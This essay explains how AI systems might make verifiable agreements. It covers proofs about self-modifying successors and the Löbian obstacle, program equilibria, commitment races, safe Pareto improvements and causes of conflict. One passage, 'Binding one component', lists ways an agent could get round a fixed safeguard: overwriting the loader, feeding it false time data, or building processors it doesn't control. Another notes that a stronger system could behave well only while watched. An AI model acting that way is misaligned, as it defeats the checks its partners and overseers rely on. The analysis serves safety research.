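An undisclosed second system would still be a problem, because inspecting one machine can't show that its owner has no others. The parties can reduce this problem by choosing agreements that don't depend on ruling out a second system. A loan of processors works because the borrower can see whether its jobs finish, and a controller that both sides have inspected can keep the processors on schedule whatever else the lender owns. A promise never to build a certain weapon is much harder to verify, because its maker could break it with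 a single hidden factory.

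## Whether a proof survives learning and self-modification

Suppose the AI systems in the two data centres each know which program controls the other's processors today. If they have agreed to lend to each other for ten years, each also needs to know how the other will behave after a decade of learning, updates and replacements. An AI system that learns by adjusting its weights becomes a slightly different program with every adjustment, and a proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

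A lasting proof would have to cover:

- every input, including the whole history of experience that the system learns from
- every change that the system might make to itself
- every successor that it might build, every successor that those might build, and so on.

A proof by induction could cover an endless chain of programs, which nobody could check one at a time. It would show that today's program keeps the agreement and hands over control only to programs that also keep it and follow the same rule for their own successors. The hard part is that the program must establish this about a successor before handing over.

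### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper models agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the same design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that Löb's theorem hinders this approval, and named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

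*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains this using an agent made of two parts. A clever but untrusted suggester proposes actions, each with a proof that it does at least as well as some default action. A simple verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default action if the proof is invalid. Building a successor is also an action, so it needs a proof too. In the data-centre case, the default could be to lend as agreed, and the verifier could require a proof that the proposed action keeps the agreement.

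Suppose this agent's verifier accepts proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), and the agent wants to build a successor with a better suggester and the same verifier.

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will depart from the default only if PA proves that the new action keeps the agreement.
2. To approve the successor, the verifier needs a PA proof that the successor's actions really will keep the agreement.
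3. PA would therefore have to prove "if PA proves that this action keeps the agreement, then it does" for every action the successor might take. The agent can't go through these actions beforehand, because the point of the successor is to find better ones than the agent could.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a statement of this form only if it already proves that the action keeps the agreement. PA would thus have to prove that every possible action keeps the agreement, including cutting off the borrower in the middle of a job.

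The verifier therefore rejects the successor, although anyone who believes that PA is sound can see that the successor is safe. Adding the missing statements as axioms would make the verifier approve anything. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ" for every φ can prove every φ, true or false.

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate because they need to prove that provability implies truth for only one statement, "both FairBots cooperate", and their code makes that statement true whenever a proof of it exists. But a successor's proof that an action keeps the agreement doesn't make the action keep it. The agent would also need to prove the implication for every action, including harmful ones, and Löb's theorem would then supply proofs that the harmful actions are safe.

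The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science use, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program designed to rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, also faces the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving such a machine unchanged as replacing it with an identical one, so it can't justify its own continued operation either. Self-improving systems in practice don't use such proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour versions with higher benchmark scores. The researchers found that these scores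 can be a poor predictor of how well an agent will keep improving itself.

### Assistants that think but do not act

An agent can avoid trusting its successor's reasoning by checking all of it. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the machine's own proof system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns only that A is provable. It can't conclude that A is true, so it has to check every line of the proof, even though it knows in advance that the check will succeed.

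The designers could spare the machine this work with a rule that whenever a proof of A would permit an action, a proof that A is provable permits it too. But this rule has gaps. If the machine proves "either A is true or A is provable", it should be able to act, since A holds in both cases, but it has neither of the proofs the rule accepts. Weaver closes such gaps by adding the notion of an "assertible" statement, meaning one that has a perfect justification, and letting the machine act on any statement it can prove assertible. The system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible", which keeps it consistent.

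This works while the assistant only thinks and the original machine takes every action. But the original machine then has to stay in charge indefinitely. A successor that acts for itself needs approval for decisions it has not yet made.

### Successors with weaker proof systems

A stronger system can justify trust in a weaker one. Let T0 be a standard system, such as the usual axioms of set theory. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 plus the same kind of axioms about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because T7 contains exactly the statements needed at step 3.

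That successor can approve one that uses T5, and after seven rewrites the agent is down to T0 and can't justify another in this way. Starting at T1000 would allow a thousand rewrites, but the designers must still fix the limit in advance. An agent that reaches the limit still takes only actions it can prove safe, so reaching it doesn't make the agent dangerous to its partner. But the agent can no longer upgrade itself, while competitors that don't require proof can.

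Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found endless chains. As Weaver describes their two constructions, each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's ability to prove things falls below a level set at the start. He thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor" that is probably unavoidable. In his own solution, the agents all share one proof system, but each has a number one less than its predecessor's, and the countdown never ends. An ordinary whole number can't count down forever, but the axioms never give the first number a value. Any single proof uses only finitely many axioms, and some large enough starting number always satisfies those, so no contradiction arises. An agent's number is how many times the word "assertible" is stacked in front of the goal. Each agent has to prove only that the goal's achievement is assertible that many times over, which is weaker than what a suspicious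 partner would want.

### Agreements with deadlines

Benja Fallenstein found a chain that is more useful for agreements, an endless sequence of sound systems in which each can prove that the next is consistent. Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough for statements that a property a computer can check holds for every whole number.

"This program never refuses a valid request" is a statement of this kind. Suppose a system proved it, but the program refused a valid request at hour 500. One could then run the program up to hour 500 and write out the run as a proof that it does refuse, so the system would have proved a contradiction. If the system is consistent, then, the program never refuses a valid request. An agent can therefore approve a successor that uses the next system in the sequence, with no limit on the number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares extend this to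 agents that add up rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less and less.

No finite run could refute "The program will return the borrowed capacity eventually", so it is not a statement of this kind. It can also lead to what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when, and trusts its own future reasoning completely. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or prove that the button will still get pressed, so doing nothing now is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. An agreement that sets a date for returning the capacity avoids this problem and can use Fallenstein's sequence.

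### Confidence instead of proof

Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that people trust themselves because of experience, not because of an axiom, and that an AI could treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as strong evidence that new considerations can overturn. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes a related point about a hypothetical program that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. If the program learns that a good argument for some conclusion exists, it could plausibly adopt the conclusion without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the program can revise the conclusion later.

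Logical induction is a precise theory of such confidence. As Levine explains, a logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a daily price, like that of a share that pays out if the statement is true, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. By definition, no trader who runs in polynomial time and can lose only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at these prices. If the inductor consistently overpriced claims that some type of program will cooperate, a trader could keep profiting by betting against them, so the inductor has to correct such errors in the long run.

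This offers limited protection in a single large bargain, because one badly mispriced statement earns a trader only a limited profit and so doesn't violate the condition. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) add in *Understanding Trust* that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't yet had time to do much computation.

They also sketch proofs that certain agents using updateless decision theory would have no reason to change themselves. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation it would be in. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent following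 either of the two most popular decision theories refuses. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying earns $45 on average. An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, but an updateless agent doesn't, because it already follows the policy it would choose then.

Under the theorem, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might be indifferent. This requires strong assumptions: each modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent must know how good its best future action will be before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move. They expect any realistic theorem to limit self-modification, because a learning agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite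 time. *Understanding Trust project update* describes a follow-up paper that treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, instead of assuming that modifications always work as planned.

How confident an agent needs to be in each rewrite depends on how many rewrites it will make. If each one independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the agreement, the chance that the agreement survives is about 99 per cent after ten rewrites and 37 per cent after a thousand. Christiano expects the number of rewrites to be closer to ten. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, so he thinks even an extreme case would involve tens of important changes, not billions. He also points out that failures of related changes tend to be correlated, which makes a long series less risky than the multiplication suggests.

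His argument is about an AI that wants its successor to share its goals. The other data centre has a different problem, since the lender might prefer a successor that breaks the agreement. Good judgement about successors would then help the lender choose a successor that would break it.

### Binding one component

The parties don't need every part of each AI system to stay the same. If a short program controls the lending, a proof about that program remains valid however the large network learns, as long as the proof makes no assumptions about the network. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of their own code self-modifying machines may rewrite.

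Over ten years, the parties may want to replace the lending program too. They could add a loader that never changes and installs a new lending program only if it comes with a PA proof that the program grants every valid request within the agreed time. PA can't prove this arrangement is safe, because that requires trusting PA's proofs. But PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove it by the argument about hour 500. The parties need that extra axiom only once, however many times they replace the lending program, because the loader always checks proofs in PA.

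The rest of the agent can still try to work round the component:

- It could overwrite the loader. The loader therefore has to sit in hardware that the network can't write to, or accept changes only with both parties' signatures.
- It could feed the lending program false information. If the program lends between 18:00 and 22:00, a clock that always shows noon would stop all lending without violating any theorem about the code. The program could take the time from a source that both parties control.
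- It could make the component irrelevant. If the lender has promised a tenth of its capacity, it could build new processors that the component doesn't know about and let the old ones wear out.
- It could persuade the other party to sign a release from the agreement.

The proof prevents none of these. The hardware can block the first, careful terms can block the second, and the third is again the problem of an undisclosed second system. An agent that learns also gets better at finding such routes, while the fixed component stays the same. For this reason, Demski and colleagues warn that a safe initial design is not enough and that the AI must also have no motive to remove its safeguards. Verifying that it has no such motive would mean proving something about the whole mind, which the component was supposed to make unnecessary. Fixed components are therefore best suited to resources that they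 physically control and that remain valuable to the borrower.

### A weaker agent checking a stronger one

Two data centres that are equally capable when they sign an agreement could be very unequal five years later. The weaker one may be unable to predict the stronger one's behaviour or find proofs about its programs, but it can still check a proof, because checking requires no intelligence. A checker that handles a million steps a second gets through a trillion-step proof in under 12 days. The stronger party also has a reason to find the proof, because a partner that follows FairBot's rule will defect without one.

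If a proof is too long even for that, the stronger party can send a short cryptographic certificate that a valid proof exists. Like Weaver's machine, the weaker party then knows that the statement is provable but not that it is true. For promises with deadlines, PA+1 is enough to infer that it is true. The certificate reintroduces the risk that the stronger party has broken the cryptography, so the weaker party is safer insisting on terms with short proofs.

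A successor is harder to check when there is no proof of how it will behave. Christiano suggests that older versions of an AI could watch their successors at work, question their arguments and examine their results, which should be easiest when the successor is only slightly better. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile on a research mentoring programme's website, describes related current work on when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human progress and the other represents AI progress.

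Christiano's suggestion relies partly on the assumption that AI design generally involves no adversary, so flaws are unlikely to be deliberately concealed. A stronger rival may be such an adversary, and could behave well for as long as the weaker party is watching. The weaker party is also more likely to miss loopholes in the terms it wants proved.

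## Choosing among the agreements that proof makes possible

Suppose two AI systems have overcome all these obstacles. Each can prove how the other's program will behave, and knows that this program is in control and will stay in control. They still have to decide what to agree on, and a very wide range of agreements would hold.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. With two players, it is also the most that a player can guarantee itself, so no equilibrium can give a player less, because that player would switch to a program that guarantees its threat point. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew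 before anyone published it.

In Tennenholtz's construction, all players submit the same program:

1. The program lists each player's part in an agreed outcome. It also lists, for each player, how the others would punish that player.
2. It compares the text of every other program with its own.
3. If all the texts match, it plays its own part in the agreed outcome.
4. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in punishing that player.

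A player who submits any program other than the agreed one gets at most its threat point, which is no more than it would have got from the agreed outcome. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreed program is CliqueBot. Unequal bargains can hold too, even if one side gains nothing. Suppose the first data centre always lends and the second lends a third of the time. The second then averages about 2.67, while the first averages 0, the same as it would get by leaving.

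Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, show that Tennenholtz's version misses some of the best outcomes. In one of their games, each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Second player fights | Second player relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **First player fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **First player relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The players could toss a coin to decide who fights, which would give each an average payoff of 5. Tennenholtz's programs can act at random, but each chooses independently, so sometimes both fight and sometimes neither does. The best equal payoff they can reach is 3.125 each, which they get by each fighting five eighths of the time.

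Kalai and colleagues add a coin that neither player can bias. Each player submits a plan for the joint outcome and a random number between 0 and 1. If the plans match, the fractional part of the two numbers' sum determines what both players do. If either player picks its number evenly at random, the result is evenly random whatever the other picks. If the plans differ, each player falls back on its punishment. This method can reach every outcome that the players could achieve by acting together and that gives each at least its threat point. The shared random numbers in Cooper and colleagues' simulating programs serve the same purpose. Neither player may see the other's number before choosing its own, and Kalai and colleagues suggest using cryptography to ensure this. For a simple coin toss, each player publishes a large number with either two or three prime factors and reveals the factors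 later. This works only if the other player can't factor the number first.

### Two programs that each demand six

A theorem that allows so many agreements doesn't help the players choose one. Suppose the two data centres have 10 units of new capacity to divide. Each submits a program that demands a share, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. The table shows the payoffs if each demands 4 or 6.

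| | Second demands 4 | Second demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **First demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If one program demands 6 of the 10 units and the other demands 4, neither player gains by changing its demand. Either would get nothing if it asked for more. Neither player gains by changing its demand if the 6 and 4 are swapped, or in any other division that uses up the 10 units, including 10 and 0. But if both demand 6, both get nothing.

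Sensible players can both end up demanding 6 and getting nothing. Demanding 4 guarantees 4, while demanding 6 yields 6 if the other player demands 4 and nothing otherwise. A player therefore expects to gain more by demanding 6 if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to demand 4. If both players are 70 per cent sure that the other will demand 4, both demand 6.

Reading each other's code doesn't prevent this. Suppose both players use Tennenholtz's program, but the first player's version lists a 6–4 split and the second player's lists 4–6. Each program finds that the texts differ and punishes the other player by demanding all 10 units. Either split would have been stable if both programs had listed it.

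A more flexible program could demand 6 but settle for 4 if it proves that its opponent will demand 6 regardless. A player who expects to face such a program does best by demanding 6 regardless. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for owners who prefer different times. Each owner expects the other's assistant to yield to a firm demand, so both submit firm demands and the meeting never takes place.

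The players could talk before choosing. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with any number of contracts, each of which takes effect only if both sign it. The buyer and seller are unlikely to pick the same one without communicating, but fairly likely to if they can talk. Players who prefer different contracts have a reason to bluff, though, and each may claim to expect the outcome it prefers, whatever it really believes (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*).

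Even honest players may fail to reach a deal. A coin toss between 6–4 and 4–6 is worth 5 units to each. But a player who is 90 per cent sure that the other will settle for 4 expects 5.4 from demanding 6, so it refuses the coin toss. If both players are this confident, they expect 10.8 units in total, and no division of the 10 available can satisfy both.

### Commitment races

A player can try to get the agreement it prefers by committing itself first. If the first data centre visibly installs a program that always demands 6, the second does best by demanding 4. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to two drivers heading straight for each other, where the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

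The post is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to any commitment that it learns about before making its own, so which agent counts as "first" depends on what each one knows, not on when each one commits. An agent can gain by committing before it has studied its opponent, but if both do so, their commitments may clash. For example, if each data centre can lock in its program immediately but needs an hour to verify what the other has done, both could lock in a demand for 6 before either has finished checking.

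Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve early on to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They use slightly different definitions of fairness, both standard, and when they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war. One definition, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two players' gains. The other, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose the second data centre can use only 6 of the 10 units. The Nash solution gives each centre 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 6.25 and the second 3.75, which is 62.5 per cent of each centre's maximum. If each centre insists on the solution that gives it more, their demands add up to 11.25 units, which is more than the 10 available.

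Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence may not avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early may lead an AI to make commitments before it is wise enough to make good ones. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argued that an artificial superintelligence could resist this pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

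A program doesn't have to commit to a fixed demand, because its commitment can depend on the other program's. One way to yield without rewarding stubbornness is to yield only some of the time. Suppose a program considers a 5–5 split fair and meets an opponent that demands 6. If it accepts 4 with probability 0.8, the opponent averages 4.8, which is less than the 5 it would have got by asking for 5. The program itself averages 3.2, instead of the nothing it would get by always refusing. This deters only opponents that expect it, though. An opponent that has already committed to 6, believing that everyone gives in, will still demand 6, and the deal will fail a fifth of the time.

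The players could also agree on a waiting period before commitments become binding. At the end of it, each would see what the other had announced and either confirm or withdraw its own commitment. But a player that found a way to bind itself in advance to confirm could again pressure the other to give way, like the driver in a game of chicken who has removed the steering wheel.

### Safe Pareto improvements

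The players may be able to agree on how to make a clash less harmful even if they can't agree on who should get what. They could do this through a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no party worse off, however the agents would have played under the original instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

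In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert that lies between them. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, because without one it is open to invasion. Both commissions would therefore raise armies, and if both also demanded the desert, there would be a devastating war. Neither parliament can predict whether the commissions will demand the desert.

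The parliaments give their commissions new instructions:

1. Neither commission may raise an army. Each can only send its country's leader to demand the desert, or refrain.
2. If both demand the desert, each commission must treat the result as being as bad as war.
3. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives its commission the same ones.

The commissions now face the same choice as before, but the options have different names. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without them, and there is no war. If only Aliceland would have demanded it, only Aliceland demands it now. The parliaments don't need to know which will happen.

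The argument assumes two things about the commissions. First, they never choose an action if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. Assuming this much is far weaker than predicting what the commissions will do. The countries also have to hold their commissions to the instructions, which they can do with a program equilibrium.

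Without the second instruction, the commissions might make higher demands. Suppose the data centres agreed only that each would get 3 units instead of nothing if their demands clashed. A player would then benefit on average from demanding 6 if it saw more than a one-in-three chance that the other would demand 4, compared with two in three before. Clashes would become more common, and a player that would otherwise have got 6 might end up with 3.

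Sauerberg and Oesterheld achieve a similar effect with side payments, without changing what anyone values. Their example is a game of Chicken in which two players can dare or swerve. The second player can also concede, which gives the first 8 and itself 0. It would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for it. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, and they bind themselves to act on the result as follows:

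| Written choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays it 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays it 4 |

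Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling gives the players no reason to write anything other than what they would have played, and it makes no outcome worse for either of them.

This method doesn't work for the 10 units. The 6–4 and 4–6 splits already use all the capacity, so no change to either can help one player without harming the other. Each player's payoffs of 6 and 4 must therefore stay the same. A change of scale that keeps two different payoffs the same keeps all of them the same, so the payoff of 0 for a clash can't change either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can get round this by selling an outside party a contract whose value depends on what they write. This makes safe Pareto improvements possible in almost every game in which the players' total payoff can vary. In tests on randomly generated games, payments between the players also made such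 improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

### Renegotiation between programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments can't or won't estimate how likely each outcome is. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead consider players who have such estimates, which may be wrong, and submit whatever program they expect to do best. In their scheduling game, the owners get 3 and 1 if both assistants choose slot 1, 1 and 3 if both choose slot 2, and 1 each if both choose slot 3. If the assistants choose different slots, neither owner gets anything.

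Each player takes the program it would have submitted anyway, its default, and wraps it in a renegotiation program:

1. Check whether the opponent is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, play it. Otherwise, play what the defaults would have played.

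If one default insists on slot 1 and the other on slot 2, and both programs propose slot 3 in that case, each owner gets 1 instead of 0. A player loses nothing by adding this wrapper, as long as other programs don't treat the player's program worse for having one.

But the players must propose the same improvement, so they could disagree about this too. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program present a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Player 1's set might contain the 3–1 outcome and everything no better than it for either player. If player 2's set also contains 3–1, they can agree on it. If player 2 holds out for 1–3 in the same way, they can still meet at slot 3.

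DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. The minimum is what a player gets in the efficient outcome it likes least, where an outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the scheduling game, the minimum is 1. Players may not want to offer more than this, because if player 1 would also accept something better for player 2, player 2 has a reason to remove player 1's favourite outcome from its own set.

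This guarantee doesn't help in dividing the 10 units, because some efficient divisions give a player 0, the same as a clash. If a clash also destroyed equipment worth 5 units to each side, the programs would replace a payoff of −5 with 0. Renegotiation can therefore prevent conflicts that are worse than giving in completely, but it can't ensure that two parties reach a profitable deal.

The players must be able to read each other's code precisely, recognise a renegotiation program, and know everyone's payoffs. Each must also be certain that its opponent won't respond to the extra offers by accepting fewer outcomes. This last assumption is doubtful, because an opponent that can count on the minimum has less to lose by bargaining harder. A program could make the extra offers only to opponents that don't respond this way, but it isn't yet clear that this repairs the proof.

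### Merging goals

The two systems could merge instead of bargaining over one resource at a time. They would build a single agent, perhaps with the joint construction described earlier, give it control of everything they own, and have it maximise a weighted sum of their goals. This agent could deal with situations that no contract had covered, and it would have no separate owners who could later come into conflict.

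The parties would still have to choose the weights. Suppose each values its capacity at the square root of the number of units it holds, so that each extra unit matters less than the one before. A merged agent with equal weights divides 10 units equally. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it gives the first party about 6 units and the second about 4. Bargaining over the weights is therefore the same as bargaining over the division. If each party's value were proportional to its units, the party with the larger weight would get everything.

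Equal weights are not a neutral choice either, because two agents' goals have no common unit. Multiplying all of the first system's values by ten would change none of its decisions while it acted alone, but its goal would count ten times as much in the merged agent. The parties need a rule for putting their goals on one scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both imply such a rule, but they generally lead to different weights. Neither party would accept weights that left it worse off than staying separate. Within those limits, the parties still have to choose among possible mergers, as they would with any other agreement.

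Fixed weights are less attractive when the parties' beliefs differ. Suppose the parties have 10 units to divide and value them in proportion to their number. The first is 90 per cent sure that demand for computing will rise next year, and the second is 90 per cent sure that it will fall. An equal division gives each 5 units. Both would prefer a merged agent that gives all 10 to whoever turns out to be right, because each then expects 9. The loser will later regret the agreement, so the merged agent must not let either party reopen the terms.

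### More than two agents

Tennenholtz's theorem covers any number of players. Kalai and colleagues explain that theirs does too, if the players who carry out a punishment can coordinate their random choices. But these theorems deal only with one player leaving an agreement at a time. If several players submit texts that differ from the agreed one, Tennenholtz's program punishes only the first of them on its list.

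Suppose three data centres can divide 10 units, and any two of them can divide all 10 without the third. They submit programs that give each centre a third or, if one centre leaves the agreement, split everything between the other two. No centre gains by leaving alone, so this is a program equilibrium. But two centres that leave together can take 5 each instead of 3.33.

Every other division has the same problem, because the two smallest shares never add up to more than 6.67, and those two centres can always do better by sharing 10 between themselves. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium, meaning an agreement that no group of players can leave in a way that benefits all its members. The renegotiation programs don't help here. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result extends to more than two players, but it applies to players who each choose a program separately, and its guaranteed minimum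 would again be 0.

The centre that a pair leaves out can try to break the pair up. If the two have agreed on 5 each, it can offer one of them 6 and keep 4. The centre dropped from the pair can then make a similar offer, and this could continue indefinitely. The first pair to make a binding commitment ends the bidding in its own favour, so each centre has a reason to commit to a partner before comparing offers. Two systems built from the same code might verify each other fastest, and could then exclude a third that would have offered one of them better terms.

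## Private information, threats and conflict

When two parties can't agree on how to divide something, one of them may try to take it by force. Fighting wastes resources, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the division they expect a fight to produce. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) proposes explanations for why rational states sometimes fight anyway. These should also apply to AI systems that answer to no common authority. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes two of them, commitment problems and unequal information, among seven risk factors for groups of AI systems.

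### Why a deal should exist

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Both therefore do better than war under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, because B then gets more than 0.3.

This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. An imbalance of power doesn't remove the range, because changing A's chance of winning moves both ends by the same amount. The range also exists even though both sides here expect a net gain from war, because a settlement within it would give each of them more.

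The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake or enjoys fighting. If A gained 0.2 from the fight itself instead of losing 0.1, A would hold out for 0.8 while B would concede at most 0.7. Proof can't help in that case, because no deal would satisfy both sides. Otherwise such a deal exists, and Fearon considers three things that could prevent it: the parties may be unable to bind themselves, each may know things that the other doesn't, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

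### Deals that neither side can be held to

A large advantage from striking first can make every peaceful division unstable. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if peace gives it at least 0.45. No division can satisfy both, because these shares add up to 1.1. Both would still prefer a division of 0.6 and 0.4 to a war in which they attack at the same moment, but neither can trust the other to wait.

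A shift in power has a similar effect. Suppose the prize yields 1 unit a year for ten years and each side would lose 1 unit by fighting a war. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, and a war in any later year with probability 0.8. War now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 units to B. If B waits, A can let it have the whole of the first year's unit, but from the second year A will concede only what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.8 units to B, so B attacks. War leaves A with only 2 units, so both would have preferred any ten-year agreement that gave B between 6 and 8. B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

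A verified program addresses both problems. Each side could put its weapons under a program that provably doesn't strike first, and A could install one that provably pays B its share for all ten years. The proof replaces the missing trust, provided that the programs really control the weapons and payments and stay in control. Staying in control is hardest for the program of the party whose power is growing, since that party will have the most to gain from getting round it and the most ability to do so.

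Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Processors are a similar source of power for AI systems. A system that gives some up is weaker in the next negotiation, so it can safely concede them only if the recipient also binds itself not to exploit the gain.

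Indivisible goods are the weakest of Fearon's three explanations, as he says himself. Two princes can't both sit on one throne, but their backers could pay each other, take turns or draw lots, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the real difficulty is again commitment. A lottery that gives A the throne with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better for both than war. But if B loses the draw, accepting the result leaves it with nothing, while war is still worth 0.3, so it fights. A program that provably accepts the result would solve this problem, and Kalai and colleagues' jointly generated random number could serve as the lottery.

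Powell also describes a cause of war that involves no shift in power. If each side must keep paying for forces to deter the other, one may decide that fighting a single war to remove the threat is cheaper. A binding agreement to disarm would save both sides the expense, but each would have to check that the other had no hidden forces. A proof about a disclosed program can't show that no hidden forces exist.

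### Facts that only one side knows

Now suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 and has costs of 0.1, as before, but doesn't know B's costs. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they are high, at 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that they are low, at 0.1. A makes one demand, which B can accept or reject by going to war.

- If A demands 0.7, B accepts in either case, and A gets 0.7.
- If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its costs are high. A gets 0.9 with probability 0.6 and a war worth 0.5 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.74.

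A therefore demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. B can't avoid the war by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say so even if they were high. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, and the German foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". States can make such warnings more believable by mobilising troops, but this is expensive and can make war more likely.

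The parties may also disagree about who would win. If A puts its chance at 0.8 and B puts A's chance at 0.5, A holds out for 0.7 and B will concede no more than 0.6. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't simply tell the Russians this, because they would not have believed a bare announcement, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

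Verified programs don't by themselves solve even the first of these difficulties. A proof about B's program can establish that it always reports the figure stored in its memory as the cost of war, but not that B's owner entered the right figure. How many processors B has and how quickly it could repair them after an attack are physical facts, which A can learn only from inspectors or instruments it trusts.

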